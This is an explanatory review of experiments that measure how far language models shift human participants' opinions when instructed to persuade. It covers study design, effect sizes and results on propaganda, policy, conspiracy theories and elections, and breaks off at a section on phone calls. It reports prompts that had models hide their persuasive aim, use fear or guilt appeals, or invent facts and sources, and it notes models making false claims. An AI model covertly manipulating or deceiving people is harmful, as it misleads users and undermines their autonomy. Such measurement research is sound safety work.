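# How Persuasive Are Language Models When Told to Persuade? Experiments with Human Participants

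## How do researchers measure how persuasive a model is?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and writes replies to what a user types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Persuasion is the deliberate attempt to influence what other people believe, intend or do by communicating with them. Since 2023, many researchers have told language models to change people's minds about a policy, a candidate, a debate topic or a conspiracy theory. They have the model write to or chat with paid participants, and measure how much the participants' opinions change.

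Researchers measure persuasiveness partly for practical reasons. A model that persuades well could help a vaccination campaign, but also a fraudster or a propagandist. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) points out that the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation as one of the risks that makers of the most capable models commit to assessing. To assess that risk, they need some way to measure how well a model can manipulate people.

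In these experiments, the persuader is the model, or sometimes the person, that tries to change an opinion. The persuadee is the participant whose opinion the researchers measure. Before the conversation, the researchers give the model a prompt, a text that sets out its task. In instructed persuasion, the prompt tells the model to move the persuadee towards a stated position.

### Why researchers tell the model to persuade

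Researchers tell the model to argue for a stated position so that they can measure its capability, meaning how well it can persuade when asked. Without that instruction, a lack of persuasion would be hard to interpret. If a model chatted with a thousand people about income tax and nobody's opinion moved, it might be unable to change minds about tax, or it might have only answered questions without arguing for anything. The instruction removes most of this ambiguity. A different experiment is needed to measure the model's tendency to persuade when nobody asks it to.

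Counting a model's manipulative replies can give a wrong idea of how much it changes people's views. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. One prompt told the model to use particular manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another gave it a hidden goal but no techniques, and told it not to deceive. On public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of the techniques under the first prompt and 8.8% under the second, but the two prompts did not differ significantly in how often participants changed their views.

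Even the 8.8% does not quite measure what the model does unasked, because the prompt still gave it a goal. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) removed the goal too. It simulated a user who doubted a claim and checked whether the model tried to persuade the user without being told to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) objects that most earlier work relies on explicit instructions and so overlooks everyday conversations, which is a fair description. Experiments with instructions show what a campaign or a scammer could get a model to do, but very little about how the same model behaves when someone asks it for mortgage advice.

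Models also do not always try to persuade when told to. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models attempt to persuade on harmful topics, regardless of whether they succeed. A model that is unwilling to persuade can be mistaken for one that is bad at it. Dementaviciute and colleagues told fifteen models to argue for false claims and tested the arguments on another model. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs, which lowered its score. When it did argue as told, its paragraphs succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across the models.

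Researchers who work with human participants check that the model followed the instruction to persuade. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes how the researchers ran four pilot studies and read the transcripts before choosing a prompt. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that the models complied in every conversation of the first experiment. They noted one exception in the second, in which Claude presented both sides of the argument instead.

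### A typical experiment

Most experiments follow a common design. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail for a study of about 77,000 people in the UK. Participants come from Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research. They pass a short writing test, read a consent form explaining that they may talk to an AI model, and give some facts about themselves. The software then assigns each participant a random political issue. The participant rates three statements about that issue from 0 to 100 and explains the rating in a text box. The average of the three ratings is the starting opinion.

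The software then randomly assigns each participant to a treatment group, which is exposed to the persuasion, or a control group. It often also randomizes which model a participant gets and which prompt that model receives. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, such as stubbornness. If the groups later differ, the cause is either the treatment or chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance alone would plausibly produce.

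The simplest prompt tells the model to be as persuasive as it can. Others prescribe a method, such as telling stories or supplying facts. In the experiments with real petitions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the prompt also told the model not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The participant then either reads a static message, which is a single text they can't reply to, or has a dialogue with the model. In the UK study, a static message was about 200 words long. A dialogue could run from two to ten turns, and the average was seven turns and nine minutes. Immediately afterwards, the participant rates the same three statements again.

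Studies differ in how much participants know about their partner. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did not tell participants whether they were writing to a person or a machine. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, the chatbot introduced itself as an AI to some participants and as a human to others. Participants in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) learned only at the end that their partner had been a language model, although they had given consent, received a warning about contentious content and could stop at any time.

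After the experiment, researchers debrief participants by explaining what the study was about and correcting anything untrue. Akbulut and colleagues had invented the charities, investment funds and food supplements that their participants discussed, so they had a lot to correct. Their debriefing consisted of a video, a text and a compulsory quiz to check that participants understood it.

Most of these teams also preregister their experiments: before collecting data, they deposit a dated plan stating how many people they will recruit and which comparisons they will make. An experiment with five models, eight prompts and six outcomes produces 240 results, and a few will look impressive by chance alone. With a preregistered plan, researchers can still explore their data, and readers can tell which analyses were planned in advance. In their first petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues examined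 whether changes in opinion went together with signing only as an exploratory analysis. They then preregistered the question for a second study with a new sample. If the plan is public, readers can also see when researchers depart from it. Chen and colleagues had announced one way of averaging across issues but used another, and reported that the results held under both.

### Control groups and people who leave

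A passive control group gets neither persuasion nor conversation. Chen and colleagues showed theirs an unrelated video, and later added participants who had seen only a blank page because a campaign advert failed to load. An active control group chats with a model about something else, which in the petition experiments was fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. Comparing against an active control group is stricter because it also removes the effects of spending several minutes with a chatbot, such as boredom or a pleasant mood.

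Some control groups also see persuasive material. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs information cards that favoured one side, so a result of zero would have meant that the model was as persuasive as the cards, not that it persuaded nobody. On food supplements, people who talked to the model without manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen an existing preference than people who saw the cards. The model may still have persuaded them, but less than the cards did.

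Participants who quit after random assignment can bias the comparison between groups, because they may be leaving in response to the treatment. If people who dislike having a machine argue with them quit, those who remain will look easier to persuade than the full group was. Quitting before assignment doesn't cause this problem. Dropout after assignment is usually low. In the UK study it ranged from 1.7% to 3.5%, with some evidence that it differed between conditions. The researchers repeated the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their initial opinion, and the main results held.

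Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants in their comparison of models with expert persuaders, and used a stricter check called Lee bounds. This method removes participants from the group that lost fewer people until both groups have lost the same share. It does this once by removing those with the highest results and once by removing those with the lowest, which gives a worst and a best case.

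### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two thousand people rate the statement "The city should close its centre to private cars". Half of them then talk to a model that argues for closure, and the other half talk to a model about recycling.

| Invented data | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment group (1,000 people) | 48 | 60 | +12 |
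| Control group (1,000 people) | 48 | 51 | +3 |

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two averages after treatment:

60 − 51 = 9 percentage points (pp)

Here a percentage point is one point on the 0 to 100 scale. Without a control group, the researchers would have reported an effect of 12 points instead of 9, overstating it by a third. The control group heard no argument for closing the centre, so something else must have caused its 3-point change. Perhaps answering the first question made people think more about the issue, or something in the news that week affected their answers.

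The error can grow when a study includes only opponents of a policy, because people's ratings vary from one occasion to the next. Some people who answered 20 the first time would more typically answer 35, so their second rating tends to be higher even if they have heard no argument. This effect, called regression to the mean, also occurs in the control group, so subtracting the control group's change removes it.

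If the effect uses only the second ratings, the first ones may seem superfluous. They make the estimate sharper. Suppose that ratings in each group have a standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, of 30 points. The standard error of the difference, which expresses how far chance alone is likely to push it, is then

√(30²/1,000 + 30²/1,000) ≈ 1.3 points

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.4 to 11.6 pp. Most of the spread, however, exists because people held different opinions to begin with. If first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, an analysis that adjusts for the first rating leaves a spread of only 18 points, and the interval narrows to roughly 7.4 to 10.6 pp. For the same precision without the first rating, the researchers would need nearly three times as many people.

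Other studies use five-point or seven-point scales, and 9 points out of 100 means nothing on those. To compare them, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation:

9 / 30 = 0.30 SD

This is Cohen's *d*. Hedges' *g* reduces *d* slightly to correct for small samples. The reduction is about 4% with 20 people and negligible with 2,000. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) had to convert the results of all seven studies they pooled in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, because none reported a standardised effect.

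A larger standardised effect can mean that the model was more persuasive or only that the participants' opinions varied less. If the 2,000 people had been closer together in their opinions, with a standard deviation of 20, the same 9 points would have been 0.45 SD.

### Points on a slider and people who change sides

When a study measures opinion on a slider, a news report that a chatbot "shifted opinion by 9 points" means that the average rating moved by 9 points. Readers may wrongly take it to mean that 9 people in 100 changed sides. The table shows three invented groups of ten people and counts anyone above 50 as a supporter.

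| Ratings without persuasion | Ratings with persuasion | Shift in the average | Shift in the share of supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| four at 20, six at 80 | four at 29, six at 89 | +9 pp | 0 pp |
| four at 45, six at 80 | four at 54, six at 89 | +9 pp | +40 pp |
| four at 49, six at 80 | four at 51, six at 80 | +0.8 pp | +40 pp |

Converting one number into the other requires knowing the full spread of ratings, because the result depends on how many people have ratings near the middle.

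Some studies report how many more people supported a policy, some report how far answers moved on a scale, and some report both. Chen and colleagues asked for agreement on a five-point scale, then recoded any support as 1 and opposition or indifference as 0. Their average effect of 0.203 on an immigration question means that about 20 more people in every 100 supported the policy than in the control group. Hackenburg and colleagues report both kinds of figure in their comparison with experts. The models moved the slider about 14 points more than the control chat did, and 48% of the people who started out as opponents ended up as supporters. That 48% includes any opponents who would have become supporters anyway.

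Akbulut and colleagues use another unit, the odds ratio. If 20% of a control group and 30% of a treatment group change sides (invented numbers again), the odds are 20 to 80 and 30 to 70, and the odds ratio is about 1.7. The share of people who changed sides is higher by half, or 10 percentage points, not by 70%.

### What counts as a changed mind

Researchers most often measure participants' agreement with a statement. Studies of conspiracy theories instead measure how confident people are that a claim is true, and studies of elections measure whom they intend to vote for. These are all self-reports, and a participant who has just spent ten minutes with an insistent chatbot may guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly. A control group does not solve this, because its members have had no such hint. However, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects still present months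 later are hard to attribute to politeness or inattention.

Politeness is less likely to affect quiz answers. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) measures compliance, the share of quiz answers in which the participant chose what the persuader had argued for. A quiz has correct answers, so researchers can also see whether the persuader left people better or worse informed. But few people care much about a quiz question, and it is easier to give in on one than on abortion or immigration.

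Researchers can measure persuasion through actions that take money or effort, such as donations and signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues let people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. In the petition experiments, a signature counted only if the participant went to a separate page, entered a name and an email address, and confirmed. Such actions measure something different from opinion ratings, rather than the same thing more accurately. The versions of the model that moved opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across fifteen combinations of model and prompt, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second study, though with so few points to compare, the researchers could have missed a moderate link. Stronger evidence is that opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came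 mostly from people who already supported it and so had not changed their minds.

Ratings of how persuasive a text seems are the measure furthest from a change of mind, because readers can rate a text as persuasive without changing their own views. Hölbling and colleagues warn that such ratings can overstate persuasion, because people give the answer that sounds right or judge a hypothetical case, and they used them only where a study had no better measure. Two of their twelve comparisons, both on messages in favour of vaccination, use these ratings.

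The best way to test whether a model changes minds is to measure people's opinions before and after it tries to persuade them, compare the change with that in a control group, and preferably measure again some weeks later. Testing whether it changes what people do requires measuring their behaviour.

### Why the persuadees are people

Experiments like these are slow and expensive, and a second language model could take the place of the human participants for almost nothing. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared nine automated tests, most of which use a model in this way, on the same fifteen models. The rankings agreed only weakly. With one unreliable test left out, the average correlation between any two tests was 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. Seven models came first on at least one test.

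A simulated persuadee is also a doubtful stand-in for a person. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, found that people and models respond to the same strong cues but differ on subtler ones. New content and assertive language sway people more, while formatting and closeness to the topic sway models more. The models' verdicts also depended on how the researchers posed the question, and every model was harder to persuade when it judged an exchange as an onlooker than when it played the person in it.

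Even with unlimited funding, researchers could not ethically test whether a model can talk real participants into serious harm. They can study that question only through automated tests with simulated participants.

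## How persuasive are model-written messages, and does conversation add to their effect?

In the first experiments on persuasion by language models, which began in 2021, participants read a static message and gave their opinion. The models used are now several generations old.

### Propaganda and policy messages, 2021 to 2022

In December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues compared propaganda written by OpenAI's GPT-3 with real propaganda (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024). They collected six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US border with Mexico. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences with the article's main point, and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples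 of style. GPT-3 then wrote three new articles per topic.

The 8,221 American participants served as their own control group. Each rated the main claims of four topics without reading about them, then read articles on the other two topics and rated those claims. Without an article, 24.4% of participants agreed with a claim. Agreement was 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's version and 47.4% among those who read the real propaganda, increases of 19 and 23 percentage points.

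GPT-3 fell short partly because two of its eighteen articles never made the claim they were supposed to make. Without them, agreement rose to 45.6%, which was no longer significantly below the figure for the real propaganda. When the researchers wrote the prompt in better English and kept only the most persuasive of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. This last figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose those articles using the same survey answers from which they calculated the result, and an article can score highest of three partly by luck.

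An increase of 19 people in 100 is large for an article of a few hundred words. Most participants had probably never wondered who would pay for the border wall or why Syria was short of medical supplies, so the article may have been the only thing they had read on the subject. Propagandists also care about cost, and at least one state-backed website has since adopted AI tools. According to *Generative propaganda* (2025), the tools helped it publish more articles on a wider range of subjects.

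Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on issues such as gun control, about which Americans have firmer opinions than about Syrian medical supplies. They ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022. In the first, they asked the model for a message of about 200 words in favour of a smoking ban in public places. They gave human participants the same request and promised $100 for the most persuasive text. People in another group each read five of the model's messages and chose the one they thought would work best. The control group read a neutral text, for example about the history of skiing.

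| Policy | Participants | Model's message | Model's message, chosen by a person | Message by a lay person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 1,203 | +3.6 pp | +5.0 pp | +3.4 pp |
| Assault weapons ban | 2,016 | +1.8 pp | +2.4 pp | +2.4 pp |
| Carbon tax, child tax credit, parental leave or voter registration | 1,610 | +3.2 pp | not tested | not tested |

The effects are small, about the size that earlier research found for political messages written by people. The true difference between the effects of the model's messages and those of the lay writers is unlikely to be much more than 2 points in either direction. Having a person choose the message added about 0.9 points on average, with a confidence interval that just reaches zero.

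Readers rated the author as better informed and more logical when the model had written the text, and as more inclined to tell stories when a human had. Yet 94% of those who read a model's text thought that a human had written it. All the messages argued in favour of a policy, and they worked better on Democrats than on Republicans. The experiment therefore could not show how well the same model would have argued the other side.

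Bai and colleagues later gave GPT-4 the smoking-ban prompt and got messages in very similar language, so they expected their results to hold for newer models. Since then, messages by newer models have had larger effects in some experiments, including the UK study described below. But the participants and issues also differed, so the newer models may not be the reason for the larger effects.

### Three generations of Claude, 2024

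In April 2024, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Its researchers picked 28 topics on which they expected few people to have settled views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each. For each of these 56 claims, five Claude models and three human participants wrote arguments of about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive human author. Other participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it and rated their support again. Three people read each argument, and the study had 3,832 participants.

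In the control condition, participants read arguments by Claude 2 against undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their ratings hardly moved, which suggests that they were not answering at random or agreeing with whatever they had just read. But this is a weak control for the main question, because people with no settled view on a topic like space ethics might change their answer without reading anything in between, which people who know that water freezes at 0°C would not do.

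Newer Claude models were more persuasive than older ones. Among the smaller and cheaper models, Claude 3 Haiku did better than Claude Instant 1.2, and among the larger ones the scores rose from Claude 1.3 to Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus. The human arguments scored highest, but the difference from Opus was not statistically significant. Most readers kept their original rating or raised it by one point.

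Successive generations of a model differ in size, training data and post-training, so this comparison can't show which of these made the arguments more persuasive. Size alone may add little to the persuasiveness of short texts. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment that found diminishing returns from model size in single political messages.

Each Claude model wrote messages under four prompts. The first asked for a compelling case that would convince a sceptic, the second for the techniques of an expert persuasive writer, and the third for logical reasoning. The fourth, which Anthropic called deceptive, let the model make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources, and it was the most persuasive overall. Logic and evidence also worked better than rhetoric and emotion, even when the evidence was wrong.

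Anthropic concluded that people may not always check what they read. Participants in a paid survey have little reason to check, so they may be easier to fool than people deciding how to vote. The prompt also allowed the model to make things up but didn't require it, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage came from false statements and how much from a more confident or detailed style.

The deceptive prompt also complicates the comparison with people. Each model's overall score is an average across all four prompts, so it includes arguments in which the model was allowed to lie. The human writers could argue in any style they liked, but they were not told they could make up evidence.

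### GPT-4 and political consultants

The human writers in the Claude study and in the experiments on policy messages were ordinary participants, so a model that matches them may still be worse than the people campaigns hire. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) therefore recruited eight professional political consultants for *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*. The consultants and GPT-4 wrote messages of under 200 words for and against three statements: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration, and that US elections are rigged. In late 2023, 4,955 Americans took part, about half Republicans and half Democrats. Each read one message on each issue, except a control group that read nothing.

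In some conditions, the prompt also told GPT-4 to use the language and beliefs of a Republican or a Democrat without revealing the party. The researchers expected readers to be more open to someone who sounded like their own side. Averaged over the three issues, imitating the reader's party made no significant difference. Compared with writing without a role, it moved opinions 1.2 points further when GPT-4 argued for a statement and 1.3 points less when it argued against one. Participants correctly identified the party GPT-4 was imitating only 46% of the time, so the imitation may have been poor.

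GPT-4 without a role was more persuasive than the consultants, by 3.0 points when arguing for a statement and by about 2.4 when arguing against. Almost all of this advantage came from messages associated with the American right:

| Message | GPT-4's advantage over the consultants |
|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | 4.1 pp |
| Deportations are a good solution | 3.4 pp |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | 6.3 pp |
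| The opposite, left-leaning message on each issue | no significant difference |

The figure for deportations is the least certain, because it does not survive a correction for making several comparisons at once.

All eight consultants were Democrats. They may have been bad at arguing for right-leaning positions they disagreed with, and a Republican consultant might have matched GPT-4. Their right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones, so they do not seem to have put in obviously less effort. The left-leaning messages are the fairer comparison, because the consultants were arguing for what they believed. GPT-4 matched them there, which is still an impressive result.

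Two features of the design limit how far the result applies to consultants in general. The study used only three expert messages for each side of each issue, so one weak text could change an average noticeably. Campaign professionals also often work in teams and may spend weeks on a message. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that newer models were more persuasive than experts in live text conversations.

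By late 2023, participants had become more likely to suspect that an AI had written the messages. When asked to guess the author, 22% of those who had read GPT-4's messages chose an AI model, compared with about 5% in the experiments a year earlier. But 25% of those who had read only the consultants' messages also chose an AI model, so people had not become any better at telling the difference. Being able to tell might not help them much, because according to Hackenburg and colleagues, researchers have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

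### Messages compared with dialogues

The first large test found no clear advantage for dialogue over static messages. This is surprising, because a persuader in a dialogue can find out why someone disagrees and respond to that instead of guessing.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on school education with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view in one of four ways. It wrote a generic message, wrote a message tailored to the participant, argued with them over six turns, or conducted a motivational interview. Motivational interviewing is a counselling technique in which the interviewer asks questions that lead people to find their own reasons for changing. The researchers predicted that the effects would increase in that order, but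 nearly all the treatments moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the motivational interview was often the weakest.

The UK study of about 77,000 people found that conversation was clearly more persuasive than a written message. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 and others talk with the same model. With GPT-4o, conversation moved opinions 2.94 points further than the message, or 41% further. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that the messages alone moved opinions by about 7 points (2.94 / 0.41 ≈ 7.2 for GPT-4o and 3.60 / 0.52 ≈ 6.9 for GPT-4.5).

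Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, made the same comparison for conspiracy theories, with GPT-5.2 and 903 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and what had convinced them, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then had a dialogue with the model, which argued against the theory, read a single message that responded to their account, or chatted with the model about something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated chat, the dialogue lowered confidence in the theory by 13.1 points and the message by 10.3.

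| Experiment | Model | Effect of message | Effect of dialogue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues, immigration and schools | GPT-4 | about 2.5 to 4 pp | about 2.5 to 4 pp | none detected |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, UK politics | GPT-4o | about 7.2 pp | about 10.1 pp | 2.9 pp |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, UK politics | GPT-4.5 | about 6.9 pp | about 10.5 pp | 3.6 pp |
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | GPT-5.2 | 10.3 pp | 13.1 pp | 2.8 pp |

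In the conspiracy study, the single message kept an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a confidence interval from 58% to 101%. The message may therefore have done as well as the dialogue, or it may have lost two fifths of the effect. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was only large enough to reliably detect differences of about 4.6 points or more. The estimated difference, 2.8 points, is almost the same as the UK figure for GPT-4o, so the two studies agree better than their headline results suggest. The UK team had enough participants to be confident that the difference was real.

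Dropout makes the conspiracy comparison a little less certain. About 5% of participants left during or after the dialogue, compared with less than 1% of those who read the message. If everyone who left had kept their original belief, the dialogue's advantage would shrink to about 2.2 points.

The American result on immigration and schools is harder to reconcile with the UK one. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they would probably have noticed a 3-point advantage for dialogue. But if dialogue increases a message's effect by 41% to 52%, it would add only 1 to 2 points to an effect of 2.5 to 4 points, and their experiments could have missed an advantage in the lower half of that range.

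### Topic, length and tailoring

The topic seems to affect the total change in people's views more than the amount dialogue adds. A single message about a conspiracy theory changed people's views about as much as a whole conversation about British politics. Participants in the conspiracy study started with belief at about 81 out of 100, which left a lot of room for it to fall. Their beliefs were also factual claims, so the model could argue against them with evidence, whereas evidence alone can't settle whether taxes should rise. Even so, dialogue added roughly 3 points in both studies. Topic also explains little of why dialogue helped in the UK but not in the US experiments, since both dealt with political issues, although the US experiments covered only two especially divisive questions.

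Length is a more plausible explanation for that disagreement. The UK dialogues lasted nine minutes on average, while a 200-word message takes about a minute to read. People in the dialogues therefore got more text and more arguments as well as a chance to reply, and the UK study had no static message of comparable length to separate the effect of the extra content from that of the conversation. The treatments in the American experiments lasted a few minutes at most, so the dialogues had less time to become more persuasive than the static messages.

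The motivational interviews support the same conclusion. The model held a conversation but offered no new information or arguments, and opinions on immigration did not change significantly, so conversation alone was evidently not enough. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that prompts that led models to make more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, which would favour a longer exchange.

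More text does not always help, however. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4, Costello and colleagues told the model to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. It wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about 18 factual claims instead of 26. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 13.8 points with the short replies and 10.9 with the long ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment had only enough participants to detect differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so it could have missed a moderate loss of persuasiveness. Still, a few hundred well-chosen words seem to produce most of the effect when someone has already explained what they believe.

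That explanation probably helped the single message too. Participants in the conspiracy study wrote down their theory and their evidence for it before the model replied, so its message could address their actual reasons. In most dialogues, the model has to discover these along the way. The single message was in effect the model's first reply in a conversation the participant had started, which is quite different from a leaflet or an advert that goes to everyone.

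Other studies tested different kinds of tailoring and found little benefit. The personalized messages on immigration and schools used survey answers about people's background and views, and did no better than generic ones. In the UK study, giving the model information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average. That figure comes from dialogues, in which participants could explain their reasons anyway, so it does not show how much the same information would improve a static message.

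The conspiracy study had no generic message for comparison, so it can't show how much tailoring contributed either. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare a full dialogue with two static texts of the same length, one that answers the reader's own reasons and one that is the same for everyone.

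## How far do conversations with a model shift political views?

In the UK study that compared dialogues with static messages, a conversation with a model moved people's views on a political issue by an average of 9.4 points out of 100. People who initially disagreed with the model's position moved by 15.2 points. Other experiments have tested whether a conversation changes which candidate people prefer, whether models also persuade when they speak instead of write, and whether people then sign a petition or give money.

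### The design of the UK study

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three studies with 42,357 different people between December 2024 and May 2025. Their total of 76,977 participants is higher because the same person could join more than one study.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,560 | Thirteen models of very different sizes, followed by a second conversation with GPT-4o |
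| 2 | 27,605 | Extra training to make small and large models more persuasive |
| 3 | 19,812 | Four leading commercial models of early 2025, with and without a system that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies |

Across the three studies, the researchers tested 19 models and gave each one a prompt chosen at random from eight. One was a plain instruction to persuade. Others were instructions to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to listen first and argue later.

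The study covered 707 political positions, far more than any of the experiments with static messages. Ten came from YouGov polls and were used in the first conversation of study 1. The researchers chose these because they had moderate public support, which left room for opinions to move. For all the other conversations, they took 384 topics from YouGov's website and had GPT-4o write another 360 positions on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and national security, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. After they removed unclear and unsuitable ones, 697 remained.

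With so many issues, a few unusually easy or difficult ones can't distort the average much. But if an experiment covers only one issue and the model persuades people to support a smoking ban, that may be because the case for a ban is easy to make.

The control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants in the treatment group received a fixed payment and could stop after two turns, but they averaged seven, which suggests that they found the conversation interesting enough to continue. However, people who sign up for online studies may be more patient with a chatbot than most people are.

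The participants were also not a representative sample of the British population. Weighting the main results to match the census on age, sex and education hardly changed them, but weighting can't correct for traits the census doesn't record, such as an interest in arguing about politics.

### The average effect and the most persuasive combinations

The 9.4-point average reflects the researchers' mix of good and bad prompts and of models, which ranged from a small one that anyone can download to GPT-4.5. A campaign would pick a strong model and a good prompt, so it would probably shift views by more than that.

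The average also includes people who already agreed with the model. Someone who starts at 90 can rise by at most 10 points, while someone who starts at 20 can rise by 80. If half of the participants had disagreed at first, a shift of 15.2 points among them and 9.4 overall would mean that the other half moved by 3.6.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what someone could achieve by choosing the best model, training, prompt and use of personal information together. They could not simply report the combination with the highest score, because it would owe its place partly to luck, like the most persuasive of GPT-3's propaganda articles. Instead, they used a method called cross-fitting:

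1. They set aside part of the data and trained a random forest on the rest. A random forest is a statistical method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. This one learned to predict how far opinions moved under each combination.
2. They used it to make predictions for the part they had set aside, and repeated the procedure until every conversation had a prediction from a forest that had not learned from it.
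3. They selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and compared the participants' actual opinions afterwards with those of the control group.

In these 500 conversations, opinions moved by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. Both figures are about 70% higher than the corresponding averages. A combination that did well by luck in one part of the data would be unlikely to do well again in another, so luck should not have inflated the estimate much.

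The figure of 26.1 is still much less certain than the averages, because 500 conversations are less than 1% of the total and only some were with opponents. Models may also be able to produce larger shifts, since the researchers could only choose among combinations they had tested, using models from before the summer of 2025.

The study measured how far opponents of a policy, such as a change to the tax system, moved a slider. It did not measure whom they would vote for, though the estimate is easy to misread as a result about elections. David Rand, who worked on both the UK study and the election experiments described below, called these people "opposition voters" when he said, in remarks reprinted by The Good Men Project, that the most persuasive model had shifted them by 25 points.

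### Candidates in real elections

Most voters in a presidential election already have an opinion of the candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a conversation with a model could change it. Three experiments concerned the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election and the 2025 Polish presidential election, and a fourth concerned a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Conversations of three to five rounds shifted preferences and voting intentions in all four experiments.

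In an experiment with about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved potential Trump voters towards her. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where opposition voters changed their attitudes and voting intentions by around ten percentage points, according to Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads*.

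The American effect may have been smaller because voters already knew so much about the two candidates. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research on the 2020 US election which found that voters are easier to persuade with information about a candidate they know less well. By the autumn of 2024, a chatbot could probably tell few Americans anything about Donald Trump that would change their overall opinion of him. But the three countries differ in many other ways, and the experiments were not designed to explain the gap.

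Particle News puts the shift towards Harris at about four times the effect of a typical political advert. Adverts have very small effects, so this sounds more dramatic than it is. Lin and colleagues also took the advertising effects from earlier research, so the people, the questions and the election differed between the two. A conversation takes much more of a voter's time than an advert.

Other evidence suggests that chatbots have no such advantage over ordinary campaigning. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two survey experiments in which chatbots and traditional methods were equally persuasive. The researchers estimated that persuasion by chatbot costs $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but that traditional methods are currently easier to scale. Comparing cost and scalability is more useful to a campaign manager than comparing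 the effects of one conversation and one advert.

Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reported that chatbots can sway voters' choices. The participants rated candidates and said how they intended to vote, but a shift in the average rating does not show how many people would vote differently.

PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* reports that the models made more false statements when they supported right-wing candidates than when they supported left-wing ones. The difference could come from the models' training text, the candidates' own claims, or the way the statements were checked. Whatever the cause, two campaigns that used the same model with equivalent prompts would not have given voters equally reliable information.

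### Phone calls and spoken conversations

In all the experiments so far, people read what the model wrote. Campaigns also telephone voters, and models can now hold a conversation by phone. Ethan Busby and colleagues at Brigham Young University and Purdue University tested such calls with about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025, and published the results in the journal *PNAS* in late 2026. Six of the researchers had also worked on the text experiments about immigration and schools.

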